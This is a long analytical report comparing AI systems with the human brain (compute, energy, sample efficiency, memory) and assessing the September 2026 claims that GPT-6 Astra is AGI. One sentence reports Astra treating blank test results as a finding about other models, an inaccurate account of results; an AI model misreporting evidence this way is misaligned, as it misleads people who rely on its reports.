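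Carlsmith puts the most weight on a count of the brain's signals. Brain cells called neurons send electrical pulses to each other through connections called synapses. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, his summary of the work, the count goes like this:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 pulses per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second

Simulating one signal's effect on the next neuron might take 1 to 100 operations, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Working out when each of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons should fire gives the same range, at 100 to a million operations per neuron per second. Carlsmith thinks the computation needed for learning probably falls within this range too, though he is less sure. He expects the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, to add little.

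A second method scales up from a task computers can already do. One image-recognition program needs about 10⁹ operations per picture, and people can recognize about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ operations per second. Carlsmith's middle guess is that recognizing pictures as well as people do would take 100 times as much, and that this task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second for the whole brain. He calls these inputs "very made-up". Similar calculations based on the retina range from 10¹² to 10²⁰.

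The third method starts from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Given that minimum, an ideal computer running on 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary operations per second. This is not a strict ceiling for the brain, which may not work by anything like ordinary operations. Carlsmith only sketched a fourth method, based on how fast the brain can move information.

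Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹. Neither figure is an estimate of the minimum. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, since a builder can learn from the count how many bricks are enough, but not whether fewer would do. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low estimates.

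According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, Nvidia's B200 chip can do about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, more than the central estimate for the brain. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as 50 brains. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The table compares these figures with the low, central and high estimates for the brain.

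| Brain's operations per second | Brains equal to one B200 | Grok 4's training ÷ 20 years of one brain | Brain's operations per unit of energy ÷ the chip's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 900 | 80,000 | 0.06 |
| 10¹⁵ | 9 | 800 | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.09 | 8 | 600 |

The chip's speed is a peak figure for very coarse 4-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, it would be about a quarter as fast. The brain also looks much bigger when the two are compared by memory. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would fill the memory of about 560 of these chips.

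Even at Carlsmith's high estimate for the brain, Grok 4's training used several times as much computation as a brain does in its first 20 years, yet the model lacked much of what a 20-year-old can do. So a shortage of computation doesn't explain the gap, unless Carlsmith's whole range is too low. More likely, the brain learns more from each operation or starts with a great deal already built in.

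### The biological anchors forecast

Open Philanthropy wanted Carlsmith's estimate for a forecast of when someone could afford to train a brain-sized model. Training means running the model over and over, so a computer just powerful enough to run it could not train it in a reasonable time. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra made the forecast in a 2020 report usually called Biological Anchors, after estimating how much computation the training would take.

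Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by Scott Alexander, explains Cotra's method for forecasting AGI. Cotra chose several biological reference points, or anchors, for the amount of computation AGI would need and took a weighted average. Some combined the brain's operations per second with different lengths of task the AI would have to learn, from seconds to years. Another was the total computation in all animals' brains throughout evolution. Cotra then projected the growth of "effective" computation, which combines spending, chip prices and better algorithms. The resulting forecast centered on the 2050s.

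Alexander, reviewing it in 2026, thought the method had held up much better than the predicted date. Cotra's projections of spending and chip prices were close. But she had assumed, mainly from a study of image recognition, that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and Epoch AI later put the improvement at about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she projected that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that is a factor of about 140,000 instead of 600. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into an updated version of the model, the forecast moved to 2030.

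A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had also played a part, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have changed another assumption to keep the forecast date respectable. Alexander replied that she had almost no other studies of algorithmic progress to choose from. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's later update shortened the forecast through about five other changes, so she had plenty of room to adjust the result.

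Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected some new method of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such method had appeared by early 2026, which favors Cotra, but that isn't much evidence for the anchors. When effective computation grows more than tenfold a year, an anchor that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only about a year, so the forecast could be right even if the brain's computation has little to do with what an AI needs.

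### Twenty watts and $19,000

ARC Prize compared the energy use of GPT-6 Astra and the human brain when it tested the model on its unfamiliar games. A brain running at 20 watts uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 0.6 cents of electricity, or 0.067 cents for each of the nine or so games a human tester attempted. Astra's near-perfect run cost about $19,000 for all 55 games, or about $342 per game, which is roughly half a million times the cost of the brain's electricity per game.

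The comparison is uneven because $342 is a price, which helps to pay for chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity, while 0.067 cents covers only energy. The energy figure leaves out the rest of the body, the cost of food, and the years of upbringing and schooling before the test. Testers' pay is more comparable to the $342 price.

| | Cost per game |
|---|---|
| Tester's brain, priced as electricity | $0.00067 |
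| Tester's pay, per game attempted | $12.78 |
| Tester's pay, per game completed | about $35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about $342 |

The third row adds the $5 bonus and assumes testers finish 42% of games, as they did on the public set. On that basis, Astra cost about ten times as much as a person per completed game. The hidden games are harder, so the true ratio is probably lower.

The gap in energy is much wider than the gap in price. Nobody has published how much electricity Astra's run used, but if electricity made up only 1% of the price, Astra used about 17 kilowatt-hours per game, or 5,000 times as much as a tester's brain. Some of this difference comes from the chip, but more of it probably comes from the long reasoning that models write between moves.

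The price of a given level of AI performance is falling very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found that the cost fell 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of doctoral-level science cost $0.30 per question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. The cost fell more slowly for game-like puzzles, by a factor of 7 to 10 a year, but even at that rate a tenfold cost gap closes in about a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a lower overall rate, between 5-fold and 10-fold a year.

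These rates may not last. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Companies may charge extra for an ability that no competitor has, so part of the early fall may be a shrinking profit margin. One of Roodman and Bye's readers countered that investors' money lets AI companies sell below cost. The detailed data begin only in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. Meanwhile, the cost of reaching a new level is rising. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that training a frontier language model has become about 3.5 times as expensive each year since 2020.

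### What a child hears and what a model reads

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. A child hears roughly 100 million words by early adolescence. Companies rarely disclose how much text their best models learn from, but *OpenResearcher* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3 Nano, a fairly small open model from Nvidia, trained on 25 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about 19 trillion words, or 190,000 times as many as the child hears.

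The totals exaggerate the difference because the model also learns far more than a teenager does. Its training text covers tax law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages. But a child speaks fluently after hearing a few tens of millions of words, and nobody would expect Nvidia's training method to produce a fluent model from so few.

One reply is that evolution did part of the learning. A newborn's brain has a layout and rules for changing its connections, both shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a model starts from random numbers. On this view, a fair comparison would compare the model's training with evolution and childhood together. But the human genome holds only about 6 billion bits, far too few to specify the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses, so evolution must have supplied mostly a good way of learning rather than knowledge. Even if evolution produced it, the brain's learning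 method is still better than the models'.

Children also take in much more than words. The optic nerve of each eye has about a million fibers. If each fiber carried ten bits a second (an illustrative guess), one eye would deliver about 80 trillion bytes in the first four years of life, which is close to the size of Nemotron's training text. Much of this is repetition, since a bedroom wall looks the same from one minute to the next. Children who are blind from birth still learn to talk, so sight can't be the main reason that people need so few words. Sight better explains why a four-year-old knows how cups and water behave.

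The third reply is that a model's training is the wrong thing to measure. A trained model can learn something new very quickly, as Astra did in ARC Prize's games. If training corresponds to evolution and schooling, then those games correspond to an adult learning a new task, and the model is ahead there. This reply is strong for tasks that resemble something in the training data, but weaker for household robots, which still failed more than half the time after many hours of demonstrations.

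### Training on a child's share of words

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on about as many words as a child encounters. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the two main tracks, one allowing fewer than 100 million words and the other fewer than 10 million. The organizers hope to find more efficient training methods. They also want models whose experience is closer to a person's, so that results from experiments on the models are more likely to apply to people.

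The competition's rules let a model go through the text ten times and use any amount of computation, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). A team can make up for some of the missing data with extra computing, which children can't do. In the competition's first year, only 39% of the text resembled what children hear or read, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025).

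Several successful entries changed the model's training task. Most language models learn by predicting the next word. The 2025 winner on one set of language tests in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and its designers changed which words they hid as training went on. Other strong systems combined the two tasks. Training on more childlike text has been less useful. *BabyBabelLM* cites research in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve a model's grammar in English, French or German.

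The 2026 round keeps the same word limits and adds a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese, as Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate new contest for Chinese. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) applies the idea to models that process images.

Many of the tests in these contests are grammar tests, such as choosing the correct sentence from a pair. A model can do well on them without being able to hold a sensible conversation. The contests have therefore shown that a model can learn a good deal of grammar from as many words as a child hears, but not that it can learn most of what the child learns.

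### Why a released model forgets

People also keep learning after their schooling ends. A model's knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. When training ends, the company normally fixes the weights and runs identical copies for all its customers. A conversation adds to the text that one copy is working from but doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts with the same weights. This is why GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage.

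Developers have good reasons to keep a model's weights fixed after release. The same weights support many different skills, so an update that teaches the model one thing can damage its ability to do another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model that learned from an accountant's files might reveal a client's finances to a stranger. Safety tests done before release would also be less reliable for a model that had changed since.

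Instead, most systems store the information they need later outside the weights. The simplest way is to have the model write notes and reread them. Notes can last for years and a person can check them, but they contain only what the model selected to record. Like a new employee reading a predecessor's handover notes, a model that reads them still lacks the experience of having done the work.

A long context, meaning a very long prompt, keeps the original material instead of a summary. Nemotron 3 Nano can take in a million tokens at once, about as many words as a child hears in a month. The model can use all of this immediately, but only while it stays in the prompt. In the standard design, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that part of the computation. Some systems summarize older material to save space, which creates the same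 problem as notes.

Changing a model's weights comes closest to what the brain does. Companies already do this when they train an existing model on new examples, but they usually do it in large batches and test the result before release. Khoja and Hiscott suggest that lasting memory may require updating the weights during use. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that a model's weights could change even within one long context.

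The clearest progress in 2026 came from carrying more information forward rather than changing weights during use. Keeping Astra's private reasoning between moves greatly raised its score on ARC Prize's games. It also cut token use by 49% on the games Astra solved both with and without this feature, and made Astra about 3.7 times as fast across all runs.

Astra could also save skills as programs, such as its maze solver, and it wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. In some ways a saved program is better than human memory, because it doesn't fade and any copy of the model can run it. But many skills, such as knowing when a chart has too much on it, are hard to write down as code or notes. Human designers often learn this over months of having their drafts corrected.

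### Which differences are limits

AI's need for computation and energy mostly raises its cost. Even at the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain, a dozen current chips can do as many operations per second as a brain. A system that uses 5,000 times as much energy as a brain can still prove a theorem. Redwood Research has some evidence that AI's progress on longer tasks doesn't depend on unlimited spending. Even when it counted only successes that cost little compared with hiring a person, the length of task that AI could complete doubled about every three months. A weakness of the method is that AI may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length.

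Energy and chips limit how many AI systems can work at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at the same time. There are billions of human workers, though an agent can work around the clock and is often faster. By late 2025 the world's AI data centers could draw tens of gigawatts, while all human brains together use about 160 gigawatts.

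Training on more examples can make up for poor sample efficiency where data is plentiful or a computer can generate it, as with programming exercises. This is much harder where each example is slow or expensive to obtain. If a project takes a year and the only feedback is whether it succeeded, a company can't run a million of them to train a model. A person may see only ten such projects in a career and still learn something from each. This is probably part of why AI is so much better at proving theorems than at choosing what to research.

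Whether forgetting is a limit depends on the job. A translator who gets a glossary and last year's documents can do without most memories of earlier work, and so can a model, though it has to reread the documents. A nurse who has looked after the same patient for months, or an engineer who knows why an old system keeps failing, relies on many small observations that never seemed worth recording. An AI whose weights never change could do that work only if its harness recorded nearly everything and the model could find the right detail when needed.

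## The September 2026 claim that general intelligence had arrived

In September 2026, two of the AI industry's best-known executives said AGI had arrived, or probably had. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had a near-perfect score on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later look back on Astra as the first AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes his closing words at the briefing in its title. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

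Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe had built OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns. OpenAI's official account listed Astra's benchmark results without using the term AGI.

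Brockman had been less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He was most impressed by Astra's computer use. A model that can operate any program through the screen, mouse and keyboard doesn't need a special connection to each one.

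OpenAI's own figures show a more gradual improvement. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. On AutomationBench, which tests business tasks that involve several programs, the score more than doubled from 18.1%, but only to 41.4%. On Artificial Analysis's overall index, Astra scored 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. Apart from the results on unfamiliar games, there was little reason to think that AGI had arrived with Astra in particular.

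### The AGI Society's check

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on general intelligence, examined the claim a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society therefore compared Astra with tests researchers had proposed since 1950. They include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in a typed conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain. Others require a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen or do the jobs people get paid for.

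The AGI Society found that no test of AGI is generally accepted, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The Society's comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. Astra might pass some of the tests it had not been given, but nobody had shown this as of September.

The review also distinguishes what Astra did from what OpenAI's models did collectively. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the AGI statements, but a stronger internal model had produced it, and Astra helped formalize and check it. Crediting Astra with the proof combines the abilities of two systems, which is reasonable for a claim about OpenAI's technology but not for a claim that one model matches one person.

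Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI changed Astra's published rate of invented facts from 4.2% to 2.0% after the launch, then changed it back. Two doctoral researchers at Stanford, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected that the company was rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the best score.

### The case that AGI was already here

Seven months before the announcement, in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that language models already had general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, and his three co-authors work on machine learning, linguistics and the ethics of AI. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the mental tasks a person can do.

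As Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, the four require breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either, and they don't require a machine to think the way people do.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary conversation. In one 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people. The second is expert work, such as winning Olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues concluded that models had reached these two levels. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they thought was too much to require because few people achieve it. AI has since come much closer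 to the third level, at least in mathematics.

Their main argument is about fairness. In a passage that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, they observe that nobody looks inside another person's head to verify understanding. People infer it from conversation and problem-solving, and Chen and colleagues want the same rule for machines. They answer several standard objections in this spirit:

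- Models state falsehoods confidently, but people also have false memories and biases.
- Models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.
- Models don't set their own goals, but an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent.
- Models need far more data than children, but a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year.

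The answer about bodies is the weakest. Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, pointed out that the definition refers to what people can do, yet the article treats a demand for human motor skills as bias toward humans. The Hawking example shows that a person can lose the use of his muscles without losing intelligence, but it doesn't explain why the simulated household robots, which had working arms, failed at chores that people could do with the same arms.

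The chess answer is sound for anyone who wants to know what a system can do today. But it assumes that learning speed is not part of intelligence, whereas Chollet defines intelligence as learning efficiency. It also doesn't help an employer whose work changes every month.

*Turing cycles* (2026) further objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". An ordinary adult has general intelligence but does not meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most paid work. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument in *Nature* and still think that AGI in OpenAI's sense is years away.

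### The case that it has not arrived

The best-known reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, a longer version of a response they published in *Nature*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticized claims about language models for years. The three argue that Chen and colleagues confuse performance on tasks with intelligence, since very different processes can produce the same behavior. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs of people, including ones they have never seen, but this doesn't show that they can reason abstractly.

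Their best evidence is an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while models tended to give a firm answer. A test that recorded only the verdicts would not have shown this difference. In Epoch AI's office, GPT-6 Astra similarly treated blank test results as a finding about other models.

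The philosopher Tim Maudlin took the same point further on Daily Nous, arguing that a table listing a good reply to every possible message would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, about as many as there are atoms in the visible universe. Maudlin replied that the table's size doesn't matter, because the example shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. He is right that they don't, but any system small enough to build has to answer new questions by using patterns that cover cases nobody stored. Optimization power depends only on the outcomes a system reaches, so it is the same whether or not the system deserves to be called intelligent.

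Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI and cite Legg and Hutter's definition as closer to the original idea. This is in tension with their objection to behavioral evidence, because Legg and Hutter's formula also measures only behavior, though across a huge variety of environments. Their complaint is therefore stronger as an objection that benchmarks sample too few situations than as an objection to using behavior as evidence.

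Some of the reply is now out of date. It plays down AI's mathematical results as quick recombinations of known techniques, applied to problems that may have stayed open because they were obscure, but the Riemann hypothesis is not obscure. It also states that models struggle with long tasks, but by November the best ones could complete programming jobs that take a skilled person several working days. Its claim that models depend on people to set up, check and correct their work still fits most of the evidence from freelance projects and offices.

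### Whether people are general

A third group thinks the question is badly posed. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that people are specialists who don't notice their own limits. Evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed, such as moving around and making sense of what they saw. People can learn chess, but even Magnus Carlsen plays badly compared with a program that is not especially hard to write. People call him good because they compare him with other people.

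Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain could learn anything a computer can compute if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, that no learning method beats the others when results are averaged over every possible problem. They would replace AGI with the goal of building an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do.

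The argument is a good one against the word "general". But most possible problems have no pattern, and nobody needs them solved, so the theorem doesn't rule out broad ability at the problems that do come up. AI can also still be compared with people. Whether an AI can do the range of things a person can is a clear enough question, even if that range is a small part of what is possible.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the more damaging objection that "human-level" refers to no fixed standard. People differ in ability, schooling and access to tools, and there is no official list of human tasks or agreed way to combine the results. Majumdar therefore defines generality much as Dhar and colleagues do, by average performance on a chosen mix of tasks, but adds a budget for computation, memory, time, practice and tools. Majumdar argues that unless the mix and budget are stated,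 the claim that a system is AGI is undefined rather than false.

Astra's overall score on a test would depend heavily on the mix of tasks. It scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's games with its best harness and passed 20.8% of the freelance projects. It would therefore score 92% on a test weighted 90% to games and 10% to freelance projects, and 29% if those weights were swapped. The budget matters too, since Astra's run on the games cost about $342 per game.

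Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix can make a system lose its AGI status. Any definition with a cutoff has this problem, but there can still be clear cases. Chen and colleagues make the same point when they say that people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't. A second proof shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. Similar limits apply to most questions about what a program will do, but engineers still learn a lot by testing programs.

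### One model under several definitions

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which first appeared in 2023, rates breadth and performance separately instead of setting a single cutoff. A general system that does about as well as an unskilled adult is "emerging" AGI. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, and the three higher levels require a system to beat 90%, 99% and 100% of skilled adults. DeepMind's researchers rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI in 2023, so by their scheme AGI had existed for almost four years when Brockman spoke.

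The table applies this scheme and four other definitions to GPT-6 Astra.

| Definition | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI*, "emerging" | Useful at a wide range of mental tasks | Yes |
| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | Expert at mathematics and software, but below professionals at most freelance projects | Not shown |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at "most economically valuable work" | Matched the professional on 20.8% of freelance projects | No |
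| Chollet: learns new skills as efficiently as a person | Fewer moves than people on 96% of game levels | Yes for the games, unknown for most other skills |
| Well-educated adult: matches such a person on ten mental abilities | No published profile, but its weights don't change with use | Almost certainly no |
| Chen and colleagues: broad and strong enough, without perfection | Earlier models already met their standard | Yes |

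Some of these disagreements are only about words and would remain even if both sides could see every result Astra would ever produce. Chen and colleagues would still disagree with Goldfeder and colleagues, because only one side calls human abilities general. Two people who agreed about Astra's failures at household chores would still disagree if only one of them thought chores count toward general intelligence.

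Other disagreements are about what Astra can do. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. A month later, Astra trailed people by about 40 percentage points on Humanity's Sixth Sense, the test of reading a scene. This result probably supports Walsh's prediction, although nobody seems to have given the questions to eight-year-olds.

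The dispute over memory is partly about definitions and partly about facts. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or in written notes is a detail, as long as it learns from its users and adapts to them. Hendrycks and colleagues would give no credit for the notes. Whether to count them is a choice of definition. It is a factual question whether a model with good notes can do the work of someone with six months of experience, and that question matters more to anyone deciding what to delegate.

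### Who moved the standard

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse critics of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* attributes this idea to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and gives several examples. People treated chess as a sign of thinking until Deep Blue won in 1997, and then they gave it less importance. When GPT-4.5 passed a version of Turing's 1950 test in 2025, the news attracted little attention.

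People had good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of broader ability, because Deep Blue showed that a machine could play it well without having that ability. But a critic who discards every test only after an AI passes it can never lose the argument, so it matters whether the critic stated the standard beforehand.

Many of the demanding standards for general intelligence are old, so critics who apply them in 2026 are not adding new requirements. Scientific American recalls that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. In 2005, Nils Nilsson proposed using the ability to do paid jobs as the test.

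Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that Marcus helped write the well-educated-adult definition and then shifted the debate to ten harder tasks from a bet. But Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on those tasks in late 2024, almost a year before the definition came out. Forrester's complaint that several of the tasks would require superhuman ability is stronger. Marcus conceded that Astra might complete one or two of the ten, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026).

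The opposite charge is that companies have lowered the standard. Huang's statements give it some support:

- In 2023 he defined AGI as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence at a fairly competitive level, and expected it within five years.
- In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start and run a technology company worth over a billion dollars, and he answered "I think it's now", as Find Way's *Jensen Huang’s definition of AGI says a lot* (2026) reports.
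- In September 2026 he gave no definition.

His September claim is defensible under the 2023 definition, and would put the arrival of general intelligence slightly earlier than he forecast. The definition he accepted in March would require evidence that Astra can build and run a large company, and nobody has produced any.

OpenAI has kept the AGI definition in its 2018 charter, but its leaders now talk about AGI differently. techtrenches.dev's *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", and that Brockman, the president, called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the Astra launch. Brockman announced the AGI era without showing that Astra met the charter's definition. The launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of paid work and the closest it has to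 a test of that definition. On a version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis, Astra ranked lower than GPT-5.6 Sol had, according to Live Science.

Some people in the industry set a high standard for AGI, while others have made the term easier to satisfy. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI. He told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who adopted the term long before the companies did, said that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. His standard is also high, because he was comparing the model with an expert.

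### Commercial interests

Huang made the firmest claim, and Nvidia had a direct interest in it. He said in his post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web. Crusoe, whose chief executive made the remark about Abilene, had been raising about $3 billion from investors.

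Critics have interests too, though usually smaller ones. Marcus writes books and a newsletter about the limits of AI, and for nearly a decade he has campaigned for systems that work with explicit symbols. *On Progress Toward AGI*, by gleem, quotes a post in which he found it vindicating that Astra builds symbolic models of its surroundings. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend replacing AGI with a goal that favors world models, the approach LeCun has promoted for years.

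OpenAI's interest is harder to judge because the term "AGI" had a contractual meaning for years. The company's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems that could earn at least $100 billion in profit. In late 2025, the agreement required an expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI, and a verified declaration would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. In April 2026, the companies changed the terms to continue the payments through 2030 regardless of technological progress.

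techtrenches.dev finds the order of events suspicious, since Brockman announced the AGI era 129 days after the change. But the change removed the clearest financial reason for OpenAI to declare AGI, because a declaration no longer saved it any money. It also meant that no panel would check the claim. OpenAI still had investors to impress. It had raised money in March at a valuation of $852 billion, and in June it confirmed that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

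## What would show the gap closing

Neither Brockman nor Huang had said beforehand what would prove him right or wrong about AGI. Others have written down such criteria, including a British government institute, a forecaster and two men who made a bet, and by December 2026 there was enough evidence to check many of these criteria.

### What makes a result informative

A result is informative if it would be likely with the gap closing and unlikely otherwise. Suppose a model is either general, and reaches human level on nine tests in ten, or narrow, and does so only on the half of tests that its developer has worked on. Reaching human level on one test is then 1.8 times as likely for the general model (0.9 ÷ 0.5). Someone who started out undecided should now put the chance that the model is general at 64%. If the model reaches human level on five unrelated tests at once, the ratio is

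0.9⁵ ÷ 0.5⁵ ≈ 19

and the chance rises to 95%.

This works only if the tests are unrelated. If one round of training can raise all five scores, five passes are hardly more informative than one. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics test called FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC Prize's games and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. These tests cover different fields, but a computer can check success in all of them, so the scores could reflect heavy training on checkable problems rather than broad intelligence.

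In August, Marcus, in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, accused enthusiasts of committing the fallacy of composition by assuming that a system great at one kind of thinking must be great at all of them. He thought mathematics was a special case because developers can generate endless problems with guaranteed answers. If he is right, gains in work that no program can grade would be better evidence that the gap is closing.

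A single overall score is also a poor guide to what a system will do next. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares it to knowing that a high jumper has cleared 85% of her attempts. Knowing that she can clear two metres is more useful, because we can then predict that she will fail at three. The researchers therefore label test questions by how much of each of 18 mental abilities they require. When they profiled six AI systems, scores varied more between abilities than between model families, so different companies' models seem to share many weaknesses. They also surveyed 410 employees in six fields, who tended to rate the same core abilities as important. If a model improved at one of these abilities, the improvement should appear in many jobs at once.

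The tasks should also be new to the model, and Prunty and colleagues doubt that most psychological tests are. Results should include a human baseline from the same test and the cost of testing the model. A more expensive run doesn't always score higher. In ARC Prize's tests on the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% without private reasoning, at a cost of about $50,000, and 62.7% with maximum reasoning, at about $26,000.

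Test results are better evidence when someone other than the developer runs the test. The Next Web, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. One was the FrontierMath score of a competing model, Claude Fable 5.1, which OpenAI lowered from 87.8% to 78%.

Predictions are especially useful because nobody can adjust them to fit the result. Chollet made one in the spring of 2026, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress toward AGI. Less than six months after the test's launch, Astra scored 99.9%, which counts as real progress by Chollet's standard.

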